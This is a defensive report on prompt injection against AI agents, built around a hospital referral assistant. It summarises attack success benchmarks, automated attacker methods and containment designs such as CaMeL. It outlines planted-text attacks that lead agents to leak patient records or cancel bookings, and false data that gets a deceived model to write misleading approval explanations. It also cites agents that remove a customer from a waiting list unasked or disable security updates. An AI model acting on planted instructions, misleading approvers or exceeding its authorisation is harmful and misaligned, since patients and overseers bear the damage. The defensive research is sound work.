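In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Their success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% against the best model from another company. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, which reports the new model's test results, and Anthropic benefits from the comparison.

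The same card gives 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's "below 4%" for GPT-5.6 is an average across attempts, so it is comparable to the 3.1% rather than the 20.0%, and the two companies' results may be closer than they appear.

Anthropic also reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that this result required two added safeguards, one screening incoming text and the other blocking dangerous actions. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. Without the safeguards, the rate was 3.70%, according to Anthropic, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 5.9% within 15 attempts, so a hospital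 can't assume that the model with the best overall result is the best for its task.

Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, had a hijack rate of 31.5% in the browser without safeguards. Attacks succeeded against the older Opus 4.6 in 2.06% of scenarios, but on a different set of scenarios. According to AgentShield's *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, the test of Opus 4.8 used an adaptive attacker and web environments kept out of training. Anthropic probably made the test harder, although the model may also have become less resistant to injection.

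In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues, university researchers outside the AI companies, trained a small open-weight model to attack larger ones. Earlier training methods had failed against Luna and Terra, two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, because the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues started with an easier target and moved to harder ones. Within ten attempts, their attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model it had never trained on.

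In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second figure implies that about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded. It matters more for the referral office, where the attacker writes letters rather than typing requests.

**November.** PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* placed attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The leading models had these rates:

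| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |

Attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time on average against the original 21 models, and 91.4% of the time against the weakest, Grok 4.5. PromptArmor's business is assessing the risks of AI products, so it benefits from high rates. The percentages are consistent with 210 results per model, which would make Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% five successful attacks. The margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order of the leaders means little. Opus 5's 10.0% is far above its 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark, which is another reason not to rely on one test.

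### Whether 2026 models have faced comparable attacks

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in November, is the closest equivalent to *The Attacker Moves Second* for current models. The researchers attacked seven models, including Google DeepMind's own Gemini 4 Argon. Sixteen AI agents worked in teams of two, shared notes and copied each other's most promising attempts. They had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios.

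Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries, and in 34% within the full budget, when the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon. It never failed within 150 tries when the attackers were less capable Gemini models. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) failed in 95–99% of scenarios within 150 tries. A hospital might choose one of these models to keep patient data on its own computers, but would then need stronger protection around the model.

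Google switched off its separate filters for these tests, so a finished Gemini product should resist injection better. The attackers also tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a set of vital signs during a tutoring task. A model may be more likely to refuse an instruction to send out patient data. But a harmless-looking action can do damage in a hospital, where moving one appointment may delay a cancer diagnosis.

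Current models have therefore faced attacks as persistent as those of 2025, and the best of them did much better than the earlier defences. The results are hard to compare, though, because Kurakin and colleagues tested no Claude or GPT model, and Anthropic and OpenAI used different attackers and tasks. Nobody has published a test of every leading product, with its safeguards on, against the same strong attacker.

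### What repeated attempts mean for the referral office

Anyone can write to a hospital, so an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate would give a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, 9.5% in 50 and 63% in 500 (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

The measured rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, below the 3.0% expected if the attempts were independent. The gap is larger for models with higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures below for Claude Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

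| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones but keep failing in the rest. For example, suppose 3.3% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 6% chance of success per attempt, and the others are immune. The average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, which matches the results for Opus 5. Even 500 attempts would succeed in only 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had the same 0.2% chance per attempt.

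The benchmark average may not apply to a hospital, which runs one assistant on the same few tasks every day rather than a random sample of scenarios. If one of those tasks is among the vulnerable 3.3%, an attacker who sends 100 hostile letters would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding. If none is, every letter would fail. The hospital can't tell from the average which case it is in. The attacker also chooses the goal, so an assistant that resists every attempt to make it send email is still unsafe if a letter can make it cancel appointments.

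An attacker's chance of success per try can also rise with practice. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If the chance per try had stayed the same, the second figure would have been about 26%. The attacking agents may have improved by sharing what they found.

An attacker writing to a hospital would usually learn much less from each failure, because a failed letter may get no reply. The attacker could practice on another model first. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. Practice therefore helps most when an attacker has already found a way past a strong model.

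A hospital can measure its risk by having testers send letters containing malicious instructions to a copy of the assistant that contains only fictional patient records. The testers should know which defences the assistant uses, make at least a few hundred attempts to trigger each harmful action, and keep the product's normal safeguards on. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because an update can make the assistant safer on some tasks and more vulnerable on others.

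### Whether the problem is nearly solved

The best models, with safeguards, now stop nearly every attack in some tests. The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may have solved injection for browsers. Schneier on Security is more cautious, saying that nobody can prevent injection in general but that developers are "getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on public websites are crude. If hospitals mainly receive attacks this crude, a leading model should ignore almost all of them.

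The pessimistic view is that any success rate above zero lets a persistent attacker through eventually. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so attackers who kept trying kept succeeding. They warn that even low rates matter when agents read thousands of outside texts a day. Automation makes it easier to keep trying, and Google's results suggest that each new generation of models will also produce better automated attackers.

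Resistance can be useful even if it eventually fails. An attacker who needs 150 attempts may give up, or may give the hospital time to notice. If a classifier catches the first ten hostile letters and somebody investigates the alarms, the hospital can switch the assistant off before one succeeds. Clerks are less likely to investigate if they already dismiss three false alarms a day.

An attack success rate of 2% within 15 attempts may be low enough for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, but no published test shows that a model can read hostile letters for years without once sending a patient's history to a stranger. These defences also would not reliably stop a forged letter that contains only false information. The hospital should choose a resistant model and use the filters, but it also needs to limit what the assistant can do after a letter has deceived it.

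## System designs that limit what a deceived model can do

Containment assumes that some attacks will deceive the model, and uses ordinary code outside it to limit what happens next. Training and filters provide resistance by trying to prevent the deception. A resistant model refuses to email a patient's history to a stranger. If an attacker deceives the model into trying, an email tool that accepts only addresses from the hospital's directory contains the attack by rejecting the stranger's address.

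Some measures are harder to classify as resistance or containment. A second language model that reviews the assistant's actions is outside the assistant, but it counts as resistance because an attacker may be able to deceive it too. A cap of five bookings an hour counts as containment, even though an attacker could still make five false bookings.

Containment helps most against an attacker who keeps trying. Even a model that is rarely deceived may be deceived after enough attempts, but an assistant with no tool for cancelling appointments can't cancel any, however many letters the attacker sends. David C advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, since a successful injection may in effect provide that access.

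### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published the CaMeL design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it.

Suppose a clerk asks an assistant built this way to send the referring doctor the date of a patient's appointment.

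1. **Planning.** One model receives the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but never the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, finds the doctor's address in it, looks up the appointment and sends an email.
2. **Running the program.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line. It stores the letter where the planning model can't read it.
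3. **Reading.** Another model, which has no tools, reads the letter. It can return only the type of value that the program requested, in this case an email address.
4. **Tracking.** The interpreter tags the address as coming from the letter. Anything the program makes from that address inherits the tag.
5. **Checking.** Before calling the email tool, the interpreter compares the address and its tags with the hospital's policy. If the policy requires a directory address and this one is missing from the directory, the interpreter refuses or asks the clerk.

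If the letter hides an instruction to email the patient's psychiatric notes to a stranger, the reading model may follow it, but that model has no email tool and can return only an address. The program has no step that fetches psychiatric notes, and the letter can't add one. The reading model could still return the stranger's address, but the policy check would reject it.

That last check matters because separating the two models isn't enough. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the two-model design he proposed in 2023 lacked this check. An attacker could change the values the assistant used, such as the recipient of an email, though not which actions it took.

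The tags can also limit who sees combined information. If an item draws on two others, only people allowed to read both may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for agents that track information in this way. Suppose the clerk and the referring doctor may read an appointment notice, but only the clerk and a psychiatrist may read a psychiatric note. Only the clerk may then read a summary of both, so the interpreter would block an email sending it to the doctor.

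CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as requiring every referral to end with either an appointment or a place in a clerk's queue. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that examines the program before any tool runs. If some path through the program would break such a rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which can then repair the program.

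### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, chat and travel. According to Kolluri and colleagues, strict policies reduced completed tasks by up to 30% in the original tests of CaMeL and FIDES, a similar Microsoft system.

Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. However, this version completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

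*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against text that makes a model mistake an outsider's words for trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender, without giving it any instructions. Without added defences, an agent running on GPT-5.2 followed ordinary planted instructions in 0.2% of tests, but this false data deceived it in almost half.

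| Defence added | False-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

The researchers had extended CaMeL's policies to cover its final answer to the user, which may explain some of the lost tasks. On CaMeL's normal setting, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded because a programming error dropped the tags from values the reading model extracted.

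Zero successes against fixed attacks would prove little about a filter, but the result means more for CaMeL, because rewording a letter cannot add a step to a program that the planning model has already written. This kind of defence also did better in adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI that rewrote attacks after seeing which had worked. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent held up against the rewritten ones. One classifier's failure rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

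### What later work has improved

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each used CaMeL, but an instruction planted in the database still caused the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent had put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. A hospital could have the same problem if one assistant summarised letters and another used the summaries to write to patients.

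One defense sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with this defense. It also reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL tags a value as secret when a secret makes a program change it, but not when a secret makes the program leave it unchanged, although the unchanged value can reveal just as much. CaMeL also retries programs that its policies have blocked. Each block can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 20 attempts could in principle distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰).

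They built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that its tracking works. An agent running on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof assumes that people have labelled the data correctly, so it would not help if a hospital marked its referral inbox as trusted.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran two policies on the same system. An agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under the FIDES policy, which forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the context. It completed 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. Without either policy, it completed 83.7%.

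### Six design patterns

A hospital may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build narrower assistants. All six are meant to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
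|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the designers didn't foresee | Almost nothing through retrieved text |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading outside text | Changing the plan in response to what it reads | Alter the contents of an email or booking |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need several documents read together | Get its own document misclassified |
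| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads but has no tools | Tasks whose next step depends on the details of the text | Alter the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks that are hard to program in advance | Alter values, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the user's exact words | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

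Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think these patterns would make an ordinary email assistant only slightly less useful, because an incoming email should seldom decide which actions the assistant takes. The referral office has a harder job, since the letter has to influence how soon the patient is seen. A program written in advance can handle this by including both possibilities, such as "if urgent, book within two weeks; otherwise, book a routine slot". The letter can then affect which branch runs but can't add a third, although an attacker who lies about the symptoms can still choose between the two.

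### The privilege-drop rule and the rule of two

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside doctor can't cancel another patient's appointment, so an assistant reading the doctor's letter shouldn't be able to either.

Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the referral assistant from opening the patient's record, because the outside doctor can't open it. The hospital would have to divide the work, so that the model reading the letter has no privileges and ordinary software fetches the record. The rule also depends on knowing who wrote the text, and the hospital often can't be sure. It should therefore give the assistant only the privileges it would give a stranger.

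Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers changes, so it applies to an assistant that cancels appointments without leaking anything. One weakness is that a designer has to decide which systems are sensitive. If a hospital didn't count its clinic diary as sensitive, an assistant that read strangers' letters and edited the diary would satisfy the rule.

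An agent may be able to change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent false answers and can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Access, credentials and outbound traffic

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The basic referral assistant breaks this rule by using a clerk's full login to open one patient's record.

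OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for. The agent should receive credentials that work only for one task and expire soon after. A criminal who stole such a credential could open one patient's record for a few minutes. If a hospital suspects an attack, it has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials separately, because stopping the agent may leave a credential that still works elsewhere.

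An agent that has permission to use a system isn't necessarily authorised to do everything the system allows. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's payment limits, but nobody asked it to renew a contract. A hospital could similarly let an assistant book appointments without authorising it to move a patient to another clinic.

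Narrowing an assistant's access may improve its ordinary work. After Kearns redesigned a medical report system, partly by limiting access, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The success rate of attacks fell from 31% to 10% through the knowledge base and from 42% to 25% through patient data fields. Kearns credits the redesign as a whole, so narrower access may not explain the gain in accuracy.

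Blocking outbound traffic limits the assistant's computers to a list of allowed destinations. The block should be in the network, where the model can't change it. Listed services can still pass data on, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak, so the list should be short and exclude services that fetch web addresses on request. The travel assistant in Meta's example opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones the model has composed.

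*Flowsh* (2026) tested a program that controls the commands an agent may run, with nobody available to approve exceptions. The agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. In 18 of the 21 failures, the program had blocked a network request or tool call that a person could have approved.

### Human approval

If a person must approve each email, an attacker has to deceive the person as well as the model. Approval matters even for internal emails, where it can look unnecessary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an internal email can't leak data outside the organisation, but it could ask a co-worker to ignore a security alert.

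Approval works badly when people see too many requests. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which users stop reading security prompts and approve them by habit. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue as a limitation of CaMeL. None of these papers measures how often staff wrongly approve an AI agent's actions in daily work, so the size of the problem is unknown.

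The problem could be serious in the referral office. If the office receives 75,000 letters a year and five are hostile, a clerk who has to review every referral will see one attack in 15,000 reviews. If ordinary code handled the routine cases and sent the clerk only 2% of the letters, including all five attacks, the clerk would see one attack in 300.

Software that tracks data can reduce the number of approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents on AgentDojo by counting the approvals each needed for the tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action averaged 48.2 requests. Asking only when an action broke a policy reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Their own agent, Prudentia, also uses the policies when it plans. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed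 slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole document, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. This saves time, but a clerk who wrongly endorsed a hostile letter would let it direct every later step. The researchers assumed that people always decide correctly, so their results measure how much work people must do, not how accurately they decide.

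People can also make a careful decision on false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes attacks on three programming assistants: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each asked the user for approval before accepting a harmful change to a program, but the deceived model wrote the explanation the user saw, which made the change look safe. In the referral office, ordinary code should therefore fill in the approval screen with the patient, the action, the recipient and the source of each value.

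### Logging and current products

Logging doesn't stop a deceived model from sending an email, but it can reveal an attack in progress. David C suggests recording the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call, including those that fail. Attackers usually have to refine their text before it works, so a series of blocked emails may be the first sign of an attack. OpenAI advises recording who started the task, which agent acted, what it tried to do, who approved the action and what changed, and removing sensitive content from the logs where possible.

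User approval has the clearest evidence of use in products. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, can read files without approval but asks for it before using other tools, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Codex and Anthropic's computer-using agent also ask before taking consequential actions. Microsoft 365 Copilot restricts where its pages can load images from and runs code in a sandbox, but researchers got past both protections.

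It is less clear how many hospitals use the stronger measures. OpenAI's guide is advice, so it doesn't show what the company's customers do. Many healthcare organisations in the Imprivata survey ran agents under clinicians' own logins, which suggests that separate identities for agents are far from universal. Kearns notes that researchers have rarely tested designs like CaMeL in clinical applications.

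### The referral assistant, redesigned

The hospital could rebuild its assistant so that no model both reads a letter and has tools:

1. Software gives one letter to a reading model, which fills in a form with the patient's name, date of birth, symptoms and requested clinic.
2. Ordinary code finds the patient. If there is no single match, a clerk takes over.
3. The code obtains a credential that opens only that patient's record and expires after ten minutes.
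4. A model without tools reads the letter and the record. It chooses one of three levels of urgency and writes a summary for the clerk.
5. The code books a slot for that level and sends a standard confirmation. If the record has an urgent flag and the model chose "routine", a clerk decides first.

Every letter starts with an empty context, and the assistant has no memory between letters. The assistant now has these rights:

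| Function | Old right | New right | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming post | The whole inbox and portal | One letter at a time | Linking related letters automatically |
| Search patient records | Every record open to the clerk | One record, read-only, for ten minutes | Checking a relative's history |
| Draft replies | Text for the clerk or the email tool | Plain text for the clerk only | Automatic answers to doctors' questions |
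| Book appointments | Add, move or cancel any booking | Add one booking for that patient, with no free-text note | Automatic rescheduling |
| Send email | Any text to any address | The date and clinic, sent to an address the hospital already holds | Replies to new practices |

These limits stop several attacks completely, but others still work:

| Attack | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|
| A planted instruction to email a patient's history to a stranger | Fails, because the model controls neither the address nor the wording |
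| An image in the clerk's summary that carries data to an outside site | Fails, because the screen shows only plain text |
| A planted instruction to cancel a clinic | Fails, because the assistant can't cancel anything |
| A request for results from a listed practice whose mailbox a criminal controls | Reveals at most the clinic and date |
| Forged letters that fill up the diary | Still works, but a cap on bookings slows it down |
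| A false statement that chest pain has resolved | Still works, unless the record has an urgent flag |
| Hidden text that makes the summary omit a blood thinner | Still works |

Even the confirmation can leak a little information, as a choice between web addresses can. A planted instruction could tie the urgency level to a fact in the record, and someone who saw the appointment date might then infer that fact. With three urgency levels, each letter could reveal at most about 1.6 bits.

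The redesign also takes more staff time. Suppose a tenth of the 300 daily letters now need a clerk for the full 12 minutes, while the rest still take 3. The work grows from 15 hours a day to 19.5, so the office needs 2.6 clerks instead of two. That is still far fewer than the eight it needed without an assistant.

Willison points out that CaMeL-style designs could improve privacy. The planning model has to be powerful, but the reading model can be smaller and might run on the hospital's own computers. The redesigned assistant needs no planning model, because programmers fixed its steps in advance. But its second model has to judge urgency, and a small model might do that badly.

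### Whether containment solves the problem

Supporters of containment make a strong argument that it doesn't matter whether the model is deceived if ordinary code controls every harmful action and an outsider's text can't change that code. But Debenedetti and colleagues themselves write that prompt injection is "not fully solved", and there are three main objections to this argument.

**People have to write the policies correctly.** In the false-data tests, Progent's policies still let through 22.2% of attacks. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through. A sensible rule can also depend on something an outsider controls. The hospital may allow emails only to addresses in its directory, but that achieves little if staff add any address a doctor's office sends them.

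This objection is weaker when the task is narrow. The redesigned assistant can take only two actions, so a security team could check every combination of patient, slot and recipient. An assistant that can do anything a clerk can would need many more rules, and staff would keep asking for exceptions.

**Many tasks need the model to act on what it reads.** Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow the content. "Deal with this referral" is close to such a request. The redesign avoids the problem because the steps for dealing with a referral are set in advance, but this isn't possible for every letter. If a doctor asks the hospital to combine two appointments and arrange an interpreter, a clerk has to do it.

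Stronger models may reduce this drawback, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such models worked better under the restrictions. Stronger models can't remove it entirely, because a policy that blocks an attacker's unusual request may also block the same request from an honest doctor.

**Wrong content can pass through permitted channels.** *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives a mild example. A user asked an agent to book one hotel, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but repeated the reviews, including the planted recommendation. The paper doesn't count this as a failure of its tracking, because the policy allows users to see public reviews. A hospital's policy must likewise let a clerk see a summary of the letter, even when the summary is false.

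Better policies can't resolve this objection, because producing the summary is the assistant's job. Most of the attacks that still worked after Kearns's redesign were of this kind. Kearns concludes that something independent of the model has to verify clinical output.

For a narrow task, containment can come close to preventing theft and unauthorised actions, provided the code and policies are right. It does much less to keep what the model writes accurate. A model that resists prompt injection is therefore still useful inside a contained system, because it may ignore hidden instructions to leave a blood thinner out of a summary.

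## Which tasks can bear the remaining risk, and who answers for it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after defences are in place. In the redesigned referral assistant, for example, a hostile letter can still make the summary leave out a blood thinner. The hospital can accept that risk, pay to reduce it further, or give the task back to its clerks. If it accepts the risk and a patient comes to harm, the law is only partly clear about who must answer for it.

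### The worst-case test

David C advises imagining an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. A hospital can use the same exercise to decide whether a task suits a language model. If it couldn't tolerate the worst outcome of such an attack, a language model may be the wrong technology for the task.

The test's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on an attack success rate. Published rates for the same model can differ fivefold between benchmarks, and a hospital can't tell which is closest to its own, but it can list what its tools do. Its disadvantage is that it treats a rare attack like a common one. An attacker who controlled a clerk's mailbox could also do serious harm, yet hospitals let clerks use email. The test therefore works best for finding tasks where even one successful attack would be unacceptable. For other tasks, the hospital still has to estimate how often attacks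 would succeed.

Any model without tools, even one whose false summary could kill a patient, would also pass the test as worded. The hospital should therefore also ask what its staff would do if they believed everything the attacker made the model write.

### Five tasks

| Task | Worst outcome if an attacker controlled the model | Who might stop it in time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a consultation note | A false diagnosis or dose in one patient's draft | The doctor who has just seen the patient | Tolerable |
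| Replying to patients' messages | Dangerous advice, or a request for passwords, in the hospital's name | A nurse or doctor who reads each reply first | Tolerable for drafts, but not for automatic replies to medical questions |
| Submitting insurance requests | Unnecessary records sent to an insurer, or a false statement that delays treatment | A clerk who checks the diagnosis and attachments | Tolerable if software fixes the recipient |
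| Changing medication orders | A fatal dose, or no dose of a vital drug | A pharmacist or nurse, perhaps with only minutes to act | Intolerable without independent approval |
| Adjusting pumps at a water plant | Lost pressure or unsafe water for a whole town | An operator, if the change is slow enough to notice | Intolerable |

A small change to a task can change whether its remaining risk is acceptable. A note-taking tool that processes only the consultation audio gives outsiders almost no way to feed text to the model. If the tool also retrieves old letters, anyone who has written to the hospital about that patient can put text in the model's context.

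An assistant that answers a patient's message using only that patient's record can reveal little that the patient isn't entitled to see. This protection is weaker if an abusive partner has the patient's password, because the assistant may reveal notes that the portal hides.

The most likely attackers of insurance requests may have modest aims. For example, a company could plant text in a document so that the assistant requests its device instead of a competitor's. The hospital can withdraw a false request, but the patient may wait weeks for the corrected one.

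An assistant that can change medication orders lets an attacker choose any drug and any dose. The AI in Utah's prescription pilot can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, if the company describes it accurately. A hospital could also have the model propose a change and require a doctor to enter it separately after checking the patient's record. That would be safer than having the doctor click "approve" beneath the model's explanation, which an attacker could have influenced.

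### The six agencies' guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Two of the six agencies are American: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first guidance from these five countries specifically about agents. It groups the risks into five categories:

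- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or a criminal steals its credentials.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is set up badly, for example by checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent does something nobody wanted. If told to keep a server running, it might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** an error or a compromised part spreads through connected agents and tools.
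- **Accountability:** so many steps lead to an action that nobody can establish what caused it.

The agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out the original referral assistant, since medical records are sensitive. But in the same document they recommend that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some organisations to use agents for such actions. The redesigned assistant is a borderline case because it reads the same records but may not count as an agent, since code fixes its steps in advance.

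Until security methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An organisation should sort an agent's actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is, and whether anyone could undo them. People, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval.

Keeping actions reversible takes resources. Suppose the referral assistant could move appointments, and the hospital kept each patient's old slot free for one working day in case the move was wrong. If the assistant moved 20 appointments a day, about 20 slots would be empty at any time.

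The Australian Signals Directorate (August 2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. If a hospital's agent did the same, another patient could lose their place on a cancer clinic's waiting list, even without an attacker.

The six agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping tasks of little value. If outside doctors filled in a web form with fixed fields for the patient, the clinic and the symptoms, ordinary software could handle many referrals without a language model.

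### Pumps, valves and power

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies wrote, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, which hospitals also use to control ventilation and power. The agencies' reason is that models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false readings, so the advice would apply even without an attack.

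The principles allow some AI near machinery. Statistical models that predict equipment failures have different strengths from language models, and the agencies describe uses for these predictive models close to the equipment. The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, where they might work on data copied out of the plant.

In a water plant, for example, the control network could send pump readings out through a one-way link, so nothing can travel back. A model on the business network reads them and suggests replacing a bearing. An engineer checks the suggestion against a separate vibration sensor and decides whether to stop the pump. Planted text could still produce a bad suggestion, but the attacker would also have to fool the engineer.

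In their voluntary guidance, the agencies also recommend having a way to return to manual control or conventional automation if the AI fails. This requires operators who still know how to run the plant by hand, a skill that CISA and its partners warn may fade.

### Restraint or adoption

The argument for restraint is strongest where mistakes cause permanent harm and waiting does little harm. A hospital that waits a year can learn from other hospitals' mistakes and will probably get a safer product, because models and system designs are improving quickly. Buying now may be hard to reverse once the hospital's experienced clerks have left. The six agencies also warn that today's tests of agents can miss critical problems, which makes it nearly impossible to confirm that a design is secure.

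The argument for adoption is that patients also suffer from delay. New Zealand's health minister has said that AI note-taking lets each doctor see one extra patient per shift. If that is right, an emergency department with ten doctors' shifts a day could see 3,650 more patients a year, though time spent checking the notes would reduce that number. A ban also carries security risks, because staff without an approved tool may turn to personal accounts, as the employee in Washington State did.

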